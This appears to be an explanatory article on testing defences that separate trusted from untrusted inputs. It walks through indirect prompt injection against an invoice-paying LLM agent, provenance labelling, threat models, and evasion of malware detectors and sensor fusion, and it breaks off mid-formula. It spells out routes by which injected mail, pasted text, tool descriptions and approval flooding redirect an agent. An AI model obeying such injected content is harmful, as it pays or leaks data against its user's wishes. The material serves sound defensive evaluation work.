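# Adaptive attacks on defences that separate trusted from untrusted inputs

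## What a trust boundary is and why it is tested against adaptive attackers

A machine-learning system often takes input from several parties, some of whom may be hostile. Spammers write much of the input to a spam filter, and a research assistant built on a language model opens some web pages that anyone can edit. Designers commonly draw a *trust boundary* between inputs that may authorise behaviour and inputs that may only inform it. *Untrusted input* is content that the designers assume an attacker may write. The defence fails if untrusted input authorises behaviour. Testers check for this by playing an attacker who knows where the boundary is.

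### The invoice assistant

A user might tell an assistant to read the new mail and pay any invoices from a known supplier. The assistant consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or move money itself. When its text has the form of a tool call, such as a request to list unread messages, the program runs the matching function and adds the result below everything the model has read so far. The model then continues from the longer text. A normal run goes through several such rounds, in which the assistant lists the mail, opens the supplier's message, reads off the amount and the account number, calls the payment function, and reports to the user.

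All of this reaches the model as one stream of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The stream contains the developer's prompt (which sets out the assistant's job), the tool descriptions, the user's request and then the tool results, including the full text of every email the assistant opens. Only the developer and the user have the authority to order a payment, but their text is in the same stream as text from whoever sent the email. The email can't be left out, because it contains the invoice.

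In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named the resulting attack *indirect prompt injection*. An attacker places text in content that a model will read while working for someone else. The attacker never interacts with the system directly, whereas most people had until then pictured a hostile user typing to the model. Greshake and colleagues listed several delivery routes, including web pages with text invisible to human visitors, snippets that a user copies and pastes without reading closely, and images. An email is enough to attack the invoice assistant, so anyone who knows the address can add text to the model's context.

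The email can mislead the model in two ways. In *instruction injection*, the model mistakes part of the body for a command, and forwards the mailbox to a stranger or pays an unrequested bill. In *data injection*, the model mistakes part of the body for a trusted fact, such as the supplier's new bank details. It still carries out the user's task, but pays the wrong account. A filter that looks for commands would miss the second email because it doesn't contain any.

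### Why SQL injection had a cure

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds its query by joining its own SQL to whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a quotation mark followed by more SQL, the quotation mark ends the text value early and the database runs the rest as a command.

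Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the query with a placeholder for the visitor's text, and sends the text separately. The database parses the query first, which fixes its structure, and only then fills in the text, so nothing in the text can become a command. Because this protection is complete, Willison (2025) rejects the common argument that security can never offer more than a mitigation that works 99% of the time.

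In 2022 he hoped that language models would likewise have one field for instructions and another for data. By April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on current architectures. One GPT-3 model already had two such fields, and attackers could still take it over through the data field. Separating the fields at the interface achieves little if the model then processes their contents in the same way.

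A database's parser can separate commands from values because SQL has a grammar that marks where one ends and the other begins. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A request in an email is the same kind of sentence as a request from the user. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside the model there is only ever a next token to predict. He would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a deputy being a program with privileges that someone without them tricks it into using. In the invoice example, the sender of the email can't make the payment himself, so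 he needs the assistant to do it for him.

The argument explains why nobody can guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart. Some attempts to teach a model the difference may still be useful, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge.

### Two places to put the boundary

Separation inside the model relies on the model to tell instructions from data. Developers train it to rank the user's instructions above anything in a tool result, or they wrap each email in markers and tell the model that nothing between the markers is a command. If that works, the invoice assistant treats a demand for money in an email as a fact about the email, not as a command to follow. Such a defence needs little engineering around the model and lets the assistant handle unusual but legitimate messages. But the model has to make this judgement again for every email, based on text that the attacker partly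 wrote.

When enforcement happens outside the model, the model can propose any payment, but ordinary program code checks the proposal against a rule before money moves. For the invoice assistant, the rule could be that the account number must match the one in the company's supplier file. Then even an email that completely fools the model cannot get a stranger paid. David C recommends relying mainly on safeguards like this, which involve no language model. But it is easy to set the rule wrongly. If an email can lead to a change in the supplier file, a fraudulent payment can pass the check. A rule can also be too strict to be usable. David C approvingly quotes one from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes a party's information drops to that party's privileges. Applied literally, it would stop the invoice assistant from paying anyone, since a supplier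 has no right to make payments from its customer's account.

### The attacker who knows the design

An *adaptive attacker* knows the defence and changes the attack to defeat it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) add that the attacker starts after the designers have fully specified the defence, and may start again if the designers revise it.

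The assumption that the attacker knows the design is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applied it to machine learning. Defenders may still keep a small secret, provided they can easily replace it if it leaks and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key qualifies, and by the same reasoning so would a new random marker that the invoice assistant's program generates for each session and puts around every email, as long as the model never reveals it. The use of markers would not qualify as a secret, because the attacker is assumed to know about it.

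Even an attacker with full knowledge of a defence is limited by its *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes the defence only if it stays within that model. Suppose the designers of the invoice assistant claim it is safe against anyone who can send mail. Someone who breaks into the accounts department and edits the supplier file has not disproved that claim, though he may have shown that it covers too little.

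Even a large number of ordinary tests can miss a rare failure that an attacker could find by choosing inputs deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of turning up the failure.

### What happened to the image classifiers

The evidence for testing this way comes mainly from defences against *adversarial examples*, which are images that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Attackers usually make them by gradient descent. They compute how each pixel affects the classifier's score, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that makes a wrong answer more likely, and repeat.

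Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images. One method retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the retrained classifier instead of the original one. The attack succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only about 10%. All ten methods failed against attacks designed for them, although two made the attacker's work noticeably harder on simple datasets.

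A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. These defences left gradient descent without a useful direction to follow, but the misleading images still existed and could be found another way. If a defence passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient, for instance, the attackers ran the step normally and then computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. One of the defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers' own strongest attack left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible.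 Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over those choices and reduced the accuracy to zero.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested by their designers against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen recent defences and broke all of them with existing tools. Many of the original evaluations had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one. This is probably the most useful of the three findings for anyone reading a defence paper today, because it means that a claim to have tested an adaptive attack is weak evidence that the defence is robust.

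Adversarial training, in which developers train the classifier on attacked images until it labels them correctly, was among the nine defences of 2018, and Athalye and colleagues could not show that it was weaker than claimed. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that it still holds up in experiments, but that it scales poorly to large models and lowers accuracy on clean images. A defence can therefore withstand an attack designed specifically for it, and when it does, that is some evidence that it works. Defences for language models have since been broken as earlier image defences were. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve of them, most more than 90% of the time.

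### Two measures and a benchmark

Percentages like that one are *attack success rates*, the share of attacked trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. An attack success rate means little without *utility*, the share of legitimate tasks that the defended system still completes. An invoice assistant that refuses to open any mail has an attack success rate of zero, but it also fails every task that requires reading mail.

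Most later results on agents come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment with 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces. It pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace, which gives 629 security cases.

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases | Example of an attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | Email a security code to the attacker |
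| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send as much money as possible to the attacker |

The banking suite resembles the invoice assistant, since one of its user tasks is to pay a bill that the agent finds in a file. In each case the agent works on the user's task with real function calls, and the data it reads contains the attacker's text. Code then compares the state of the environment before and after the run to check whether the money was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because an injection good enough to fool the agent might also fool the judge.

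They report utility twice, once without any attack and once under attack, where a task counts only if the agent solves it with no adversarial side effects. They also score collections of attacks, counting a case as lost if any attack in the collection succeeds. Write $s_{k,i}=1$ if attack $k$ succeeds in case $i$ and $0$ if it fails. Over $N$ cases the collection scores

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_k s_{k,i},$$

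which is never lower than the score of the best single attack. Two attacks that each succeed in half the cases, but in different halves, score 50% apart and 100% together. When Debenedetti and colleagues let the attacker choose among four wordings for each case, success against GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, rose by a further 10%.

The models in that first study are long out of date, but two of its observations still help when reading a table of results. First, more capable models tended to be *easier* to attack, apparently because weak ones accepted the injection and then botched the attacker's task, so a low attack success rate can reflect a weak model. Second, an average can hide the cases where a defence fails. One simple defence had the model choose the tools it would need before it read any untrusted data, which cut attack success to 7.5%. It worked because many user tasks only require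 reading, while the attack requires writing. In 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack, so the defence gave no protection. The invoice assistant has the same problem, since it cannot do its job without the payment function.

AgentDojo is still in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user task and attack in it, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tested 13 models from six providers on its four suites. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to extend it with attacks fitted to each new defence, but many people have run it only with the attacks already in it. Used this way, it is a *static benchmark*, a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence under test. Narisetty and colleagues object that most of the headline figures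 for enforcement outside the model come from such tests.

AgentDojo also limits attacks to marked places in the data where a third party could write, such as the body of an email. Tool descriptions enter the model's context too, but no attack in the original 629 cases alters them. A defence can therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo without being tested against an attacker who writes a tool description.

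## Listing the inputs and who can influence each

A tester can find such gaps before running any attack by listing everything that reaches the system and working out who can influence each item. In *MATRA*, a method for assessing the risks of a particular agent, Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) use the architecture documents, source code and deployment settings to draw a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows the program's parts, its data stores, the outside parties and the paths between them. The list includes every path that leads to the model or to the code that checks the model's proposals. For the invoice assistant, including the checking code adds the supplier file to the list.

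### Four questions about each input

For each input, the tester asks who writes it, who decides when it appears, who can crowd it out, and what it may authorise.

More parties can often influence an input than the design suggests. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines an agent in which each measurement comes with a text field about its source. A language model reads that field when it explains the agent's behaviour. The text comes from upstream systems, although the field looks internal because the agent's own program passes it along. An attacker can set the text by breaking into one of those systems, or simply by registering their own data source.

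Someone who cannot write an input may still control its timing. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) sorts the contents of a screen by who produced them. It treats the word "created" above a post as the platform's text but the time next to it as the poster's, because the poster chose when to post. Similarly, the sender of an email can time a false invoice to arrive just after a real one.

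An attacker can also keep the model from reading an input. If the invoice assistant lists only the twenty newest messages, anyone can hide the bank's fraud warning by sending twenty newer messages. If the program drops the oldest text when the model's context fills up, a long enough attachment might push out the developer's rules.

It is best to ask, for each value an action needs, which inputs may authorise it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots that take orders through a language model, lists the allowed sources for every field of a mission. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can normally set the destination, while a trusted sensor can update the robot's current position. For the invoice assistant, the decision to pay would have to come from the user and the account number from the supplier file, but the amount could come from the invoice. Without this detail, a tester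 might write "authorises nothing" next to the mail body and overlook data injection, which, as *SPA* (2026) notes, needs no malicious instruction.

### The list for the invoice assistant

| Input | Who writes it | Who decides when it appears | What can crowd it out | What it may authorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer prompt | The developer, and any extension that can add system messages | The program, in every session | Long tool results, if the program drops old text | The assistant's job and its limits |
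| User turn | The user, and whoever wrote the text the user pastes | The user | Long tool results, if the program drops old text | Paying invoices from known suppliers |
| Mail body | The sender | The sender | Newer mail | Nothing, though it may supply the amount |
| Sender field | The mail service, using the sender's address | The sender | Newer mail | Treating the mail as a supplier's |
| Attachment | The sender, or whoever made the file | The sender, once the assistant opens it | Other attachments | Nothing, though it may supply the amount |
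| Tool description | The tool's developer, who may be an outside company | The program, when it loads the tool | Descriptions of similar tools | How the assistant uses the tool |
| Stored memory | The assistant, based on earlier reading | The program, when a note seems relevant | Newer or closer-matching notes | No more than the sources of the note could |
| Approval screen | The program, using values the model proposed | The program, when the model proposes a payment | A flood of other approval requests | The payment |

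Even the developer prompt may contain text the developer didn't write. Microsoft warns developers who use its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, that the components supplying background material and conversation history can insert messages in any role, including the system role. A component that retrieves documents could therefore insert someone else's text as a system message.

The tool description can influence the model early, because the model reads it before calling any tool. The approval screen comes last and carries the most authority, but the model fills in much of what the user sees there. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) counts the approval channel among its trusted parts, yet the strongest attacker it considers also floods the user with approval requests. Willison predicted in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) that users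 would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible.

A designer cannot always make an input safer. Van hamme and colleagues applied their method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, in a scenario where a developer uses it to answer customers' email. A malicious customer hides instructions in an attachment, and the agent follows them by looking up other customers' records and sending them out. The researchers rated this risk 9, the highest possible score. Cutting off network access for the agent's command line did not lower the rating, because the tool for sending messages ran elsewhere. Restricting the recipients of outgoing mail and removing links from the agent's replies lowered it to 3. The likelihood of a successful injection stayed high throughout, since the agent's job is to read customers' mail. These are expert ratings, not results of attacks, but they suggest that when a designer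 cannot remove a hostile input, they should limit the harm it can lead to.

### Stating the claim under test

Let $u$ be what the attacker writes, $t$ the inputs that the design trusts, and $f(u,t)$ what the system does. Many testers hold $t$ fixed and check whether $f(u,t)$ is safe for every $u$. For example, in *RAISED* (2026), which trains agents to resist injections, the attacked context differs from the clean one only inside tool results.

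Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, put the same idea into a formal definition. Let $p(u,t)$ be the probability that the system violates its policy, and let $u_0$ be harmless content that reveals the same permitted information as $u$. A defended agent meets their definition if, for every efficient way of choosing $u$,

$$|p(u,t)-p(u_0,t)|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The same $t$ appears in both terms, so the definition doesn't cover an attacker who can change it. Alpay and Alpay limit the damage by counting all tool output as untrusted, which leaves the system prompt, the user's request and the application's policy in $t$. A design that also trusts sender fields leaves out more.

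An attacker chooses $u$ indirectly, by taking an action $a$, such as registering a web domain one letter away from the supplier's and sending an invoice from it. The action determines both the mail body, $u(a)$, and the sender field, $t(a)$, which the mail service fills in truthfully. The tester needs to know whether $f(u(a),t(a))$ is safe for every action $a$ in the set $A$ of actions open to the attacker.

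The test with $t$ fixed can only understate the attacker's success. Suppose the tester tries a set $U$ of texts with the trusted inputs at $t_0$, and the attacker could deliver each of those texts without disturbing $t_0$. Then some action in $A$ produces each tested pair $(u,t_0)$, and the attacker may have other actions besides. A maximum over more options cannot be smaller, so

$$\max_{u\in U}p(u,t_0)\;\le\;\max_{a\in A}p(u(a),t(a)).$$

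A test can find no successful attacks even when a different attack would succeed every time. For example, the invoice assistant might pay any invoice whose sender is in the supplier file, and anyone might be able to get into the file by filling in a form on the company's website. If a tester sent a thousand cleverly worded invoices from an address that isn't in the file, none would succeed, but an attacker who filled in the form first would get paid every time, even without clever wording.

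The inequality depends on the attacker being able to deliver the tested texts. If the tester puts hostile text in an email that carries the supplier's real address, a stranger may be unable to send such an email, and a successful attack in the test would then overstate the danger. The tester should either drop the case or add to $A$ the action that makes it possible, such as breaking into the supplier's mailbox.

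If no action in $A$ changes $t$, a test can hold $t$ fixed without missing any attacks. A designer who wants to rely on an input should therefore argue that no action in $A$ can change it. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* makes this argument for the browser's address bar. No site can write into the bar, the user chose the first page, and the agent may only click links to trusted addresses, so the agent's own navigation cannot put an attacker's text there. If a later version let the agent follow any link, the argument would fail and the address bar would need testing.

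A mail body that imitates a sender field does not change the real field, so the test with $t$ fixed covers such bodies if the tester includes them in $U$.

### Who assigns the labels

Many defences attach a *provenance label* to each piece of data, recording where it came from and how far the system trusts it. Ordinary code can then refuse a payment if the account number is labelled untrusted. This works only if the labels are right, so whatever assigns them also belongs in $t$. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. They expect deployments to fail at this step, when someone has to decide which header, stretch of text or upstream agent to trust.

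Nearly all designs trust the user's turn. Willison pointed out in 2023 that this fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text. If an accountant pastes a supplier's message into the chat and asks the assistant to deal with it, the supplier's text gains the user's authority. *PerMIT* (2026), a defence for agents with persistent memory, records whether the user typed or pasted each block, and does not let the model set that record. This catches the accountant's paste, though it would presumably miss an account number that she retyped by hand.

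Somebody also has to decide what happens when a label is missing. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, a part of Agent Framework that labels content and checks the labels before a tool runs. The version released that May treated unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgot to label a web-search tool, the framework would have treated every search result as the company's own data. Microsoft listed this among the limitations and asked developers whether they wanted a stricter default.

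In later documentation, Microsoft makes unlabelled tool output untrusted by default. A content item with no label still counts as trusted, on the assumption that developers control such data. The documentation also describes a fallback in which an undeclared tool's output takes the combined label of its inputs. That suits a tool that summarises text, but it would make a web page trusted if the search terms came from the user. It isn't clear from the documentation whether the fallback or the untrusted default takes precedence, so a tester should run a tool without a label and check which label the framework assigns to its output.

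Developers also sometimes label inputs using a proxy for trustworthiness. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a prototype whose connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, labels files and issues from private repositories trusted and those from public ones untrusted. This rule is easy to apply and probably right most of the time, but it can mislabel content if someone with access to a private repository is hostile or has copied in a bug report from outside.

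Proving that data came from a particular tool doesn't help much either, because a mail tool that works correctly can still return fraudulent emails. *MemLineage* (2026) gives results from sandboxed or audited tools only a middle level of trust, because a cryptographic signature can establish which tool produced a result but not who influenced its contents.

Users can do little to correct any of this. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) looked at 21 production agent systems and found none that let users label data as trusted or untrusted, although eight of the papers they reviewed dealt with such labels. They attribute this less to the effort of labelling than to a mismatch between the labels and how people think about their data.

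### Why one label per message is too coarse

An email mixes text from different sources, so no single label fits all of it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of an email that a tool returns by who controls them. The mail service generates the message's identifier and the sender field, while the sender controls the subject and the body. If a program labels the whole message trusted, it trusts the body as much as the sender field. If it labels the whole message untrusted, the invoice assistant stops working, because the rule that it pays only known suppliers depends on a trusted sender address.

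Microsoft's launch example for FIDES cautiously put the title, body and author of a GitHub issue into one item and labelled it untrusted. This prevents attacks, but it also prevents developers from writing a rule that accepts requests only from the project's maintainers. The later prototype can label any field of a tool's result separately.

Finer labels are more work for whoever connects the tools, and they bring back the problem of defaults. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system in which each field inherits the trust level of the whole object unless the integrator sets it separately. If an integrator marks mail as trusted and forgets to override the body, every field has a label, but the body is wrongly labelled as trusted. A tester should therefore check the label on each field of an actual message rather than rely on the claim that the system supports field-level provenance.

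*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* proposes a safer default for screens, masking the content of every application and uncovering only the regions that its rules identify as trusted. A missing rule may prevent the agent from reading a button, but it doesn't expose the agent to untrusted content.

Labels on fields are hard to maintain once a model has read the fields together, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists as an open challenge how to choose which parts of the model's context to label and track separately. *Kairos* (2026), which monitors agents from outside, conservatively gives anything the agent writes to storage the merged labels of everything it read beforehand. If the invoice assistant reads a stranger's mail and then saves a note that a supplier has changed banks, the note is still untrusted in the next session. The drawback is that a correct note from the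 user's own instructions also becomes untrusted if the assistant read a newsletter first.

### What published threat models hold fixed

Papers from 2026 draw the line between $u$ and $t$ in different places. *CounterSteer* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activations to suppress injections, takes a narrow view that it calls standard, in which the attacker controls only content in tool results and cannot change the system prompt, the user's turn or the formal tool descriptions. *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker, can also place text in memory and in messages from sub-agents, which are helper agents that the main agent calls. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) adds tool descriptions and *skills*, which are instruction files that extend what an agent can do. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, treats every channel except the system prompt as possibly hostile, including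 what the user types.

| Threat model | Mail body | Stored memory | Tool description | User turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CounterSteer* | Yes | Only if a tool returns it | No | No |
| *AutoPI* | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No |
| *Blocking at the Boundary* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Munirathinam | Yes | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

The entries show whether the attacker may write each input of the invoice assistant. Suppose a defence makes the assistant obey everything in the user's turn and nothing outside it. It would be perfectly robust under *CounterSteer*'s threat model, while under Munirathinam's the text the accountant pastes would defeat it. Both results would be correct, but "robust" would mean something different in each, and a reader who compared only the attack success rates would not notice.

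"Robust" also means something different when a paper assumes the model can't be trusted. *CounterSteer* is robust to the extent that the model rarely acts on the attacker's text. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* includes an attacker who has taken over the model completely, so that it obeys every injection. Its defence is robust if the surrounding code still blocks every harmful action the user didn't authorise. The paper therefore assumes that this code, the tools and the approval channel can be trusted.

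Some threat models exclude attackers who can respond to queries. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) excludes tools whose reply depends on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs, because the attacker would see the query, possibly with the user's data in it, before choosing a reply. If the invoice assistant checks each invoice on a web portal that the supplier runs, a hostile supplier could read the query and tailor its reply, so a proof under this threat model would not apply. In the notation above, the supplier's action would have to be a strategy for answering queries rather than a fixed text.

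An attacker may also be able to influence data that he cannot read. Munirathinam assumes an attacker who knows the source code and the detection thresholds but not the records that each deployment builds up. One of his detectors uses such records to become stricter with a source after a series of near misses. In his test, after ten inputs from one source had each scored below the threshold, the detector blocked a later input from that source that scored even lower. The attacker's own messages go into those records. If a company's deployment counted all incoming mail as one source, a stranger could send ten suspicious messages and get a genuine supplier's invoice blocked.

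## Classifiers and sensors that relied on inputs assumed out of reach

Before anyone built agents on language models, designers of malware detectors and self-driving cars relied on inputs they thought an attacker couldn't change. Researchers then attacked those inputs and recorded how much effort the attacks took.

### A fraud score with one input held fixed

Suppose a payment company scores every message that asks a customer for money:

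$$\text{score} = 0.6\times\text{text risk} + 0.4\times\text{account risk}.$$

The text risk measures how closely the wording resembles known fraud, and the account risk depends on the age and history of the sender's account. The company flags any message that scores 0.5 or more. The designers expect fraudsters to reword their messages, so they included the account risk as something fraudsters can't change.

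| What the fraudster does | Text risk | Account risk | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.86 | Flagged |
| Rewords the message | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.56 | Flagged |
| Ages the account | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.66 | Flagged |
| Does both | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.36 | Passes |

A tester who tried only new wordings, and never got the text risk below 0.4, would report that the defence held. Varying one input at a time would also miss the attack, which works only when the fraudster both rewords the text and ages the account. Ageing the account alone would fail even if the account risk fell to zero, because the original text contributes 0.54.

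Once the text risk is 0.4, the fraudster only needs an account risk below $(0.5-0.24)/0.4=0.65$, not one as low as 0.3. The tester should therefore ask what it takes to bring an account from 0.8 to just under 0.65, which may be far less than a spotless history requires. The account risk still helps, since a fraudster who leaves it at 0.8 has to get the text risk below 0.3.

### Features that malware needs in order to work

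A malware detector usually turns a file into a list of features, such as whether it contains a script, and a classifier scores the list. An attacker can change many of these features freely, but the file has to remain harmful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, looked for features of malicious PDF files that an attacker can't change in isolation without breaking the attack. They called these *conserved features*.

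To find the conserved features, the researchers deleted the objects in each malicious PDF one at a time and opened the result in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a file does. If the file was still malicious, the deleted object wasn't essential. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless PDF and repeated the check. For SL2013, a detector that examines a PDF's internal structure, this left 8 conserved features out of 6,087. Half involved JavaScript, which PDF files can contain and run.

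Tong and colleagues used the conserved features in adversarial training. A simulated attacker changed feature values to make malicious files look harmless, and the researchers retrained the detector on the results. In one version the attacker could change any feature, and in another it could not change the conserved ones. They tested the detectors with EvadeML, a program that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in real PDFs and uses a sandbox to check that the files are still malicious. The table gives the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML found no version that escaped detection. Hidost is a later version of SL2013.

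| Training | SL2013 | Hidost |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 16% | 2% |
| Simulated attacker changes any feature | 62% | 70% |
| Simulated attacker leaves conserved features alone | 87% | 100% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own attacks | 96% | 98% |

The gain came with little loss of accuracy on ordinary files. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. With the conserved features held fixed, the AUC stayed above 99.9% for SL2013 and at about 99.8% for Hidost. Both detectors lost some accuracy at very low false-alarm rates.

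The version of SL2013 that used only the conserved features stopped EvadeML every time, but it was much less accurate overall. When Tong and colleagues set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. Malware may need a feature that many harmless files also have, so a feature that is hard to change can still be poor evidence of malice.

Attackers could also get around the conserved features without removing them. The PDF format allows a name to be written as character codes, which a PDF reader decodes but the feature extractor of another detector, PDFRate, did not. Tong and colleagues rewrote the names of essential objects this way, including those for JavaScript, and a classifier that used only conserved features then caught none of the files. The fully retrained classifier caught 98% of the same files, presumably because it had also been trained on many other features.

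Detectors retrained on EvadeML's attacks did very well against EvadeML, but they mostly caught nothing when tested against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features. Detectors trained with conserved features held fixed caught everything in the same test. MalGAN produced lists of features, not working PDFs, so this evidence is weaker, but it is still a good reason to test a defence with an attack that its designers didn't train on.

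### What real programs allow

An attacker can't set feature values directly, because he has to produce a program that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out four constraints on such an attack. The attacker can make only certain changes, the program must still do its job, it must look plausible to a human analyst, and the changes must survive any automatic clean-up before classification, such as the removal of unused code.

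These constraints make attacks harder to plan. An attacker who copies code from a harmless app to gain one feature that looks benign also brings in other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call *side-effect features*. Some of these may look suspicious, and the attacker generally can't calculate their full effect in advance.

DREBIN is an Android malware detector that adds up weights for the permissions, web addresses and other components in an app. To evade it, Pierazzi and colleagues collected code fragments from harmless apps and estimated each fragment's total effect on DREBIN's score, including side effects. They then transplanted fragments into malicious apps until the score fell far enough. The transplanted code never ran because it sat behind a condition that was always false, though an automatic analysis would struggle to detect this. The attack succeeded with every app that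 their program-analysis tool could process without crashing.

The attack had the same result against Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. The attack had to change more features, but modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds, and the modified apps looked about as normal as those that evaded the original DREBIN. Counting changed features therefore overstated the attacker's effort, since one transplant can change many features at once.

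Even without an attack, the hardened detector caught fewer malicious apps. Pierazzi and colleagues tuned Sec-SVM to lose at most 2% of AUC, but it detected only 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in their test set (69%), while DREBIN detected 5,330 (90%). The two detectors may have had different false-alarm rates at those settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but a small change in AUC can clearly accompany a large change in how many malicious apps a detector catches.

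### Scores that added content cannot lower

Pierazzi and colleagues only added code, so another possible defence is a *monotonic* classifier, whose score never falls when a feature increases. If an attacker can only increase features, a file that the detector flags stays flagged whatever they add. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues proposed monotonic classification for malware detection in 2018. A monotonic version of DREBIN would have resisted the transplants, because extra code could not have made an app look less suspicious.

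Under this guarantee, a classifier can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a detector looks for network code and an uninstaller. Of 110 malicious programs, 100 have only network code and 10 have both. Of 110 harmless ones, 10 have only network code and 100 have both. An ordinary classifier can flag programs that have network code but no uninstaller, which catches 100 malicious programs with 10 false alarms. An attacker can evade it by adding an uninstaller. A monotonic classifier has to score programs with both features at least as high as those with network code alone, so if it flags programs with only network code, it must also flag those with both. It would then catch all the malware but also flag every harmless program. Real detectors use many more features, so they should lose less accuracy than the one in this example.

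*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two ways to get a robust detector. Designers can use any classifier if they extract only features that are hard to modify, or they can use a monotonic classifier if the attacker can only increase the features. The second condition typically rules out common features such as histograms. If a histogram records each byte value's share of a file, adding more of one value lowers the share of the others.

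The 2025 paper also proves that, with suitable processing of the features, every robust classifier can be interpreted as a monotonic one. Monotonicity is therefore less restrictive than it first appears, but the difficulty is then finding the right features. The paper's system, ERDALT, learns the processing and the classifier together. *More Is Never Less* (2026) pursues monotonic learning as a practical defence against attacks that add content.

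The guarantee still holds only if feature values can't decrease. Rewriting names as character codes changed features from present to absent without changing the PDF's behaviour, so a monotonic classifier with the same extractor would have had no guarantee against this attack.

### Fooling the sensors of a self-driving car

Self-driving cars usually combine several sensors, and many engineers expected this *sensor fusion* to protect against attacks as well as ordinary faults. They assumed that an attacker couldn't fool all the sensors at once. If a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, each miss an obstacle 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both miss it only 0.01% of the time. But the errors may not be independent when an attacker causes them, even if they are in ordinary driving.

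#### Taking over the position estimate

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) attacked the positioning software in Baidu Apollo, a self-driving system then in use in Chinese taxis. The software combines GPS positions, motion measurements and a lidar-based position. Cheap transmitters can fake civilian GPS signals, but the lidar should correct the resulting error.

Apollo combines the positions with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to a reading when its current estimate is uncertain. In one dimension, with a current estimate $x$ and a new reading $z$, the update is

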